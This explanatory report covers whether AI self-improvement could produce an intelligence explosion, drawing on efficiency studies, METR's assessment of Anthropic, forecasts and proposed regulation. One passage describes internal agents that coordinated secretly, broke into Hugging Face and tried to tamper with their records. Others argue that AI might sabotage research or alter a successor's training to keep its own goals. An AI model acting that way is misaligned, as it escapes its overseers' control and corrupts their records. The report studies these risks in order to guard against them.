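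An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of that gain, researchers took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to match its original performance. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network. This is less than the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because some innovations partly do the same job. Adding estimates for better data and other advances they couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

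The rest depended largely on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. At the scale of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for a further factor of 3.7. With the smaller advances included, the combined factor was about 3,360.

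This is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Small errors in the LSTM trend would change the result considerably. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. But the direct comparison, in which the gap grew from 7.9 to 29, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

The finding matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion because some of what looks like steady discovery is growth in computing power, and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Companies kept buying more chips throughout this period, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew every year, even when nobody discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models of the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a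 year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with a slightly older type of transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as that type.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version as a formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is AI capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company has more computing power. In such a world, automated researchers could produce brilliant algorithms that nobody could yet use.

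There is also evidence of rapid progress at modest scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues studied only pretraining up to 2023. They cite an estimate that the later switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still look for such gains.

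Data could also limit the loop. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that companies can keep producing data for later stages of training, and AI may help make it. That would be easiest for skills that a computer can check, and hardest for the kinds of judgement that AI research still lacks.

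### Chips for running AI researchers

Even if a company has enough compute for experiments and training, it also needs chips to run its AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models have become much more valuable for research. The growth also leaves fewer chips for everything else, unless the company buys more.

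In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models how better AI increases the research that a fixed stock of chips can do. In standard growth models, enough weak researchers can equal one strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does per chip. A model that starts writing better code on the same chips has become more efficient, because it could already write code.

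Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit output. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and the company has unlimited chips. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output rises at most tenfold, as with the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61 between tasks, the limit is about 370-fold, because abundant automated work can partly make up for scarce human work.

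If only AI capability improves, an AI company spreads the same chips over more tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 2,000 more. Even if AI can do every task, the company's research capacity can't exceed that of 3,000 researchers.

A software-driven intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, the work done per chip rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. As in Ord's equation, λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both conditions must hold, so the outcome depends on the slower of the two kinds of progress.

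Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Work per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, that gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort has thus made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress going.

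Tadepalli estimates the capability return from the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for how well research tasks substitute for one another, he gets a return of 3.45.

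| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations in which it exceeds 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it is in 80 per cent of the simulations.

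That finding may depend too much on the time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But a short decision about which problem to study may be harder for AI than a long programming job. If AI is improving much more slowly at such decisions, the estimated capability return is too high, and judgement could be the tighter limit. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated. The individual ratings would allow a more direct test, but the company has released only totals.

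The efficiency return is so close to 1 that a small change in the data can reverse the conclusion. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff. Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power and assume that total effort triples each year. With that growth rate, the efficiency return falls to 0.84.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study is more favourable to an explosion. They estimated that software doubles between 1 and 4 times for each doubling of research effort, so their whole range is at or above the threshold. They assumed AI had already automated all AI research, which removes the problem of tasks only people can do. They also counted better performance on existing tasks as a capability gain, while Tadepalli counts it as efficiency. Tadepalli lists other estimates, from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

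Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training. If either is a strong complement to research labour, an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest. A company could have enough capable and efficient AI researchers to meet both conditions and still have most of them waiting for experiments to finish.

### How much must each index point add?

Cunningham and colleagues derived their threshold of 15 per cent per index point without modelling each input separately. They multiply three numbers:

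return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The condition becomes

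1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1,

so *x*, the gain in research effort from each additional point, must exceed about 0.15.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI clearly helped engineers. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. Multiplying the three numbers then gives about 0.56.

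Much of this depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how far productivity would have had to rise over the same 16 points to reach the threshold, with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Rise in productivity needed |
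|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 790-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.10 | 3.2-fold |

The reported fourfold gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the highest estimate, but it falls well short under the others. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be too small under all of them.

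The growth of research effort is also uncertain because no company has published how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. If the rapid growth in coding models means effort is more than tripling each year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to go public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

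Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying staff numbers, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR found that progress had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively credited about 80 per cent of the change to AI.

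Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

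If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is far less than the fourfold gain that staff reported, but both figures can be right if extra labour has diminishing returns or experiments limit how much it helps.

The earlier switch to reasoning models might explain part of the speed-up. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures fits two straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR's comparison period already includes many months of reasoning models, so the switch probably doesn't explain most of the later increase.

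Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. According to METR, the company's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it describes the redacted evidence in general terms. It also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available evidence against an imminent shortage of chips or judgement, because METR saw data that other researchers have had to guess at. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is to limiting the loop.

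Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part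 in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The company had told investors only that it might do so imminently.

### Twice as fast, but below the threshold?

METR's result may seem to contradict Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. But a loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. In their calibration, each unit of progress eventually leads to another 0.56 units through better AI researchers. Those lead to a further 0.56 × 0.56, and so on, for a total of

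1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + … ≈ 2.3.

Progress would settle at about 2.3 times its old rate as long as staff and chips kept growing as before, and would slow if they stopped growing. We might therefore see a one-time doubling from a fairly strong loop that never becomes self-sustaining. We might also see one early in an explosion, when the three numbers multiply to more than 1 but the effects have only begun to build up.

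More observations over time would help tell these cases apart. If the speed-up levels off while models keep improving, the loop is probably below the threshold. If the speed-up keeps growing from 2 to 3 to 4, the feedback is becoming stronger, though growing supplies of chips could produce some of the same pattern. Anthropic's staff and computing power grew throughout METR's comparison, so the comparison can't show what would happen if both were held fixed.

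### The most important missing measurement

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his simulations produce an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grows slowest. Cunningham and colleagues also put the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, although they mean efficiency in training models and Tadepalli mainly means efficiency in running them.

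AI companies could measure both on their current models, but even perfect figures for past growth wouldn't easily separate the effects of research labour and computing power, because the two have grown together for years. This is largely why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ so much. Gundlach and colleagues found that part of the past growth in efficiency may also depend on ever larger training runs.

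Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing, and compare the results. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human labour. A cheaper and rougher option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

It would be most useful to know how much algorithms improve when a company adds AI researchers but no chips, with the improvements tested on both small and large models. If ten times the AI labour produced nearly ten times the progress, a shortage of chips for experiments would be a weak objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion. If it produced almost no extra progress, better AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

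## What this means for intelligence-explosion scenarios

An exact measurement of the self-improvement loop would show how fast AI could improve, but not how dangerous the improved systems would be, because that also depends on what they can do outside AI research. A system could be strong at AI research, at other work, at both, or at neither, and the amount of warning people would get differs from case to case.

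### A system strong in both abilities

Good's ultraintelligent machine would have both intelligence and the ability to improve itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that once AI can do AI research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They fear that AI would then improve faster than society could adapt. People who no longer did the research might also lose the skill to notice problems, and so lose control of the systems. A state with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to attack first.

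Outsiders might see little of an intelligence explosion at first. Companies use new systems internally before they sell them, and a software-driven explosion needs no new chips or buildings. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its research speeds up tenfold just after a release. By the next release, its models would have advanced as much as they used to in five years. Customers would see one large jump, or nothing if the company kept its best model for research.

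Much of what outsiders know about automated research comes from figures companies choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing.

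The wider world might also change slowly at first, because even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and legal permission. But these delays may slow protective uses of AI more than harmful ones. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

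### A system strong only in improving AI

If AI could improve itself but do little else, outsiders would mainly notice cheaper models and higher scores in programming and mathematics. The system could not run a business or plan a war, so such an intelligence explosion would do little direct harm as long as the system's abilities stayed this narrow.

However, the separation might end suddenly if the system discovered a more general training method or built another system with the abilities it lacked. Several years in which AI transformed its own development and little else would then be poor evidence about the following year, but governments might conclude from those years that they had nothing to prepare for.

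Some dangerous skills are also close to those used in AI research. A system that is good at improving programs will probably be good at finding flaws in them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has urged immediate upgrades. So the models affected national security before either company had released them.

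### A system strong only in affecting the world, or in neither ability

AI that could do a great deal in the world but could not speed up its own development would be much easier to anticipate. It would improve at the pace of human research, and people would usually encounter weaker versions before stronger ones.

AI could still cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI well short of superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear war or a pandemic, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Human researchers might also build superhuman AI without AI's help. If a dangerous level of ability is 32 times today's, AI that doubles in ability every year will reach it in five years without an explosion. Evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak is therefore a reason to expect more time before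 AI becomes dangerous, but only an indirect reason to expect less harm.

Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026, when OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on tests of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident involved neither an intelligence explosion nor a released product.

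A system weak in both intelligence and self-improvement can still do harm, through mistakes in a hospital or cheap fraud, but people could see most of the damage as it happened and correct the causes. Few systems are likely to stay in this group for long, since companies will keep improving AI. A system can also have one dangerous skill that its low average score doesn't reveal.

### Three types of explosion

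If a shortage of chips limits recursive self-improvement, AI might be able to supply more. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software, including training methods and data. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips, which includes mining raw materials and building factories.

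Forethought expects the loops to start in that order. AI companies own the computers and data that software research needs. Chip designers work at other companies and often pass their knowledge on in person, so AI developers have less to train on. Chip production requires advanced robots as well. Each wider type of explosion includes the loops of the narrower ones:

| Type of explosion | Work that AI must take over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
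|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | Many months, to fit out factories and print new chips | 75% | 10<sup>18</sup>-fold |
| Full production chain | All of this, plus the physical work of making chips | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10<sup>23</sup>-fold |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software quality, so an algorithm that halves the chips needed for a task doubles effective compute. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the probabilities exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

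On these estimates, the software loop alone is too weak to accelerate in half of all cases, but all three loops together are too weak in only a tenth. Adding chips and factories would therefore be enough in four-fifths of the cases where software alone falls short. This partly answers Vinding's objection that progress would soon depend on hardware and energy. If robots can build robots, doubling their number doubles how many more they can build, and hardware production becomes part of the loop. But each round of the wider loop takes years, compared with months for the software loop.

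The two abilities become harder to separate as the loop widens. A system that was good only at algorithms could drive a software explosion, but expanding the whole production chain requires some system in the loop that can run mines, factories and construction sites. A system that can do that already has considerable ability to affect the world.

The types also differ in who would notice and who would gain. A software explosion could happen in existing data centres, most likely in the United States, and would concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that included chip technology would probably also involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that included production would need new factories and power plants, which are hard to hide. Forethought thinks this type might favour China and the Gulf states, because of their industry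 and looser regulation.

Forethought puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day. At that speed, a software explosion would go through its whole 10<sup>12</sup>-fold range in 40 days. But if training a model still took three months in each round, doubling every day would require a gain of about 10<sup>27</sup>-fold per round, far more than the entire range. Progress could approach the top speed only if rounds shrank to days or weeks, so Ord's minimum generation time matters even for an explosion that stays finite.

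Forethought also considers it fairly plausible that the software loop could raise effective compute about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slow down. The wider explosions would follow later, and slowly. People who saw the burst end might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the decisive steps soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to automate all white-collar work.

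Their most important evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
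| Extending the rise in the research speed-up that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods use data about Anthropic, so they are not independent checks on one another. If METR's estimate is too high, some of the other predictions will be too early as well. METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models.

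The forecast depends on a close link between AI's ability to do AI research and its ability in other fields. AI would have to overtake experts in almost every other field either at the same time as it overtakes AI researchers or within about a year afterward. If better algorithms did little for skills that are hard to check, AI could overtake AI researchers in 2027 but take many more years to overtake the other experts. Even after that, hospitals and courts could keep human staff.

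It also depends on assumptions about limits. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Extending a recent trend also assumes that its causes will continue, including growth in chips and staff. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. The trend in research taste may be the weakest of the five, because AI agents have done badly at open-ended research.

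Within about two years, the group has overestimated the pace of AI and then underestimated it, which suggests that its dates could easily be wrong by more than a few months. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, a figure the group later revised to about 75 per cent. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their predicted dates only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they now infer for November.

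### Who would start the loop?

Many discussions of an intelligence explosion assume that the AI system itself would pursue one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument for this in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. A more capable system is better at achieving almost any goal, whether winning at chess or making paper clips. A system that pursues a goal competently will therefore have a reason to improve itself, even if nobody made self-improvement one of its goals.

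Salib argues that the same reasoning should make a capable system wary of building a better one. Suppose an AI system's makers rewarded it for producing paper clips, and it came to value bending metal into the right shape because bending had earned the reward. It now trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. This improvement for the makers is a disaster for the first system, because a more capable rival will now use the metal for casting instead of bending.

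Developers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI system in a virtual world earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers moved the system to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless.

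Omohundro had also argued that systems would try to protect their goals from change. Salib argues that this gives systems a reason not to improve themselves, because a system that cannot control what its successor will value must choose between greater capability and keeping its goals. He thinks most systems will be able to recognize this danger before they can improve themselves, since ordinary people understand it and very few of them can do AI research. Giving a successor the right goals seems harder still. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at roughly human level until someone solves that problem, "at least if AIs have their way".

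So far, progress has sped up instead. This doesn't refute Salib, because companies still decide whether to train the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol helped train Luna when its developers told it to, but Luna was a smaller model and posed little threat to it. Salib expects that people might continue anyway, since each company fears that if it stops, a competitor will not.

Salib's argument applies most clearly to training a new model, and less clearly to changes that leave the model's goals alone. He accepts that faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement for the system. The system could probably also rewrite the program around itself with little risk to what it values. The argument doesn't cover a system with no picture of its own goals, which people could use as a tool for improving AI. Salib considers this a serious danger, and such a system is close to one that is strong only in improving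 AI.

Salib suggests that a reluctant system could still affect the loop by spoiling researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. This would be a motivational obstacle of the kind Chalmers had in mind, and people might mistake it for ordinary failed experiments. Chan and colleagues worry that a system might instead tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. A company that lets AI run its research needs to be able to detect both kinds of interference.

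For now, people start the self-improvement loop, so they can also slow it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

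### Separate thresholds in company policies

AI companies' safety policies already treat the ability to self-improve separately from other abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has one category for AI self-improvement and others for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if it can help a novice create a known threat, and in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the higher "critical" level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is lower, at twice the earlier pace of progress.

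Separate thresholds make sense if one ability can grow without the other. A model might help a terrorist but do nothing for AI research, or the reverse. But each test covers only a model that already exists. Even if the tests find no weapons danger in a model, it could still speed up research enough to produce a dangerous successor before the next round of tests. Once a model crosses the threshold for AI research, the company should test for the other dangers more often.

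### Rules aimed at the loop

The mildest rules would require companies to report what is happening. Ord proposes reporting generation times, which would show whether rounds were getting shorter, but not whether each round was achieving more. Suppose a company's rounds always take three months, but the gain in each rises from 1.5-fold to twofold and then to fourfold. The reported generation time would stay the same, while the time needed to double ability would fall from about five months to three, and then to one and a half.

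Chan and colleagues propose broader reporting to governments and independent auditors. Companies would disclose the pace of progress, the share of research that AI contributes, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Outsiders could then estimate whether the self-improvement loop was close to sustaining itself. Outside inspectors might also work at the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. However, reporting would not slow progress by itself, and it would not reveal a system that was dangerous but poor at AI research.

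A cap on the pace of AI progress would directly limit the self-improvement loop. Hashim and colleagues report that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from three members of the US House of Representatives, would let a federal agency set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The agency could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

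Regulators need to measure capabilities to enforce a cap on them. A cap based on benchmark scores could miss progress on work that no benchmark covers. Inputs such as chips are easier to count, but a limit on chips would miss the better algorithms that make up a software-driven explosion. Neither type of cap would stop developers from reaching a dangerous model slowly. Chan and colleagues, who also suggest limits on capability growth, add that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite. Companies abroad could carry on, although Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

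California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers use for AI research and make them wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*), the bill could also lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities.

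The waiting period would lengthen each round of improvement. Suppose a company takes three months to train each model, and each model is twice as capable as the one that helped build it. If the company can use each model immediately, capability grows 16-fold in a year. With a three-month wait, it grows fourfold. The limit on computing power might have a more temporary effect. If a company has to cut the share of its chips used for research from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, but triples its stock of chips every year, its research computing will return to the old level in about six months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share to hold research back.

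SB 27 covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a large enough model. If better algorithms made the same research a hundred times cheaper, a company could do it for $10 million and fall outside the law. A software-driven intelligence explosion could therefore weaken a rule intended to slow it, unless regulators kept lowering the spending threshold.

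### Rules aimed at results

The MONITOR Act, introduced in the US Senate, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to the rules for new medicines. By contrast, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would allow a ban on releasing or using a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

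These rules could catch a model that was good at designing weapons but useless for AI research, which a cap on the pace of progress might miss. They are much weaker against an intelligence explosion inside a company. A developer that needed permission only to release a model could keep using it internally to build the next one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so release approval wouldn't have stopped them. Anthropic's draft covers use as well as release, but a model used only for AI research may pose no imminent threat, even if its successors will.

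Blocking releases may also let unused ability build up, ready to take effect as soon as the rule ends or a company breaks it.

The SAFE AI Act would combine both kinds of rule. It would limit the pace of progress, place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. By then, at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would have made progress that used to take almost three years.
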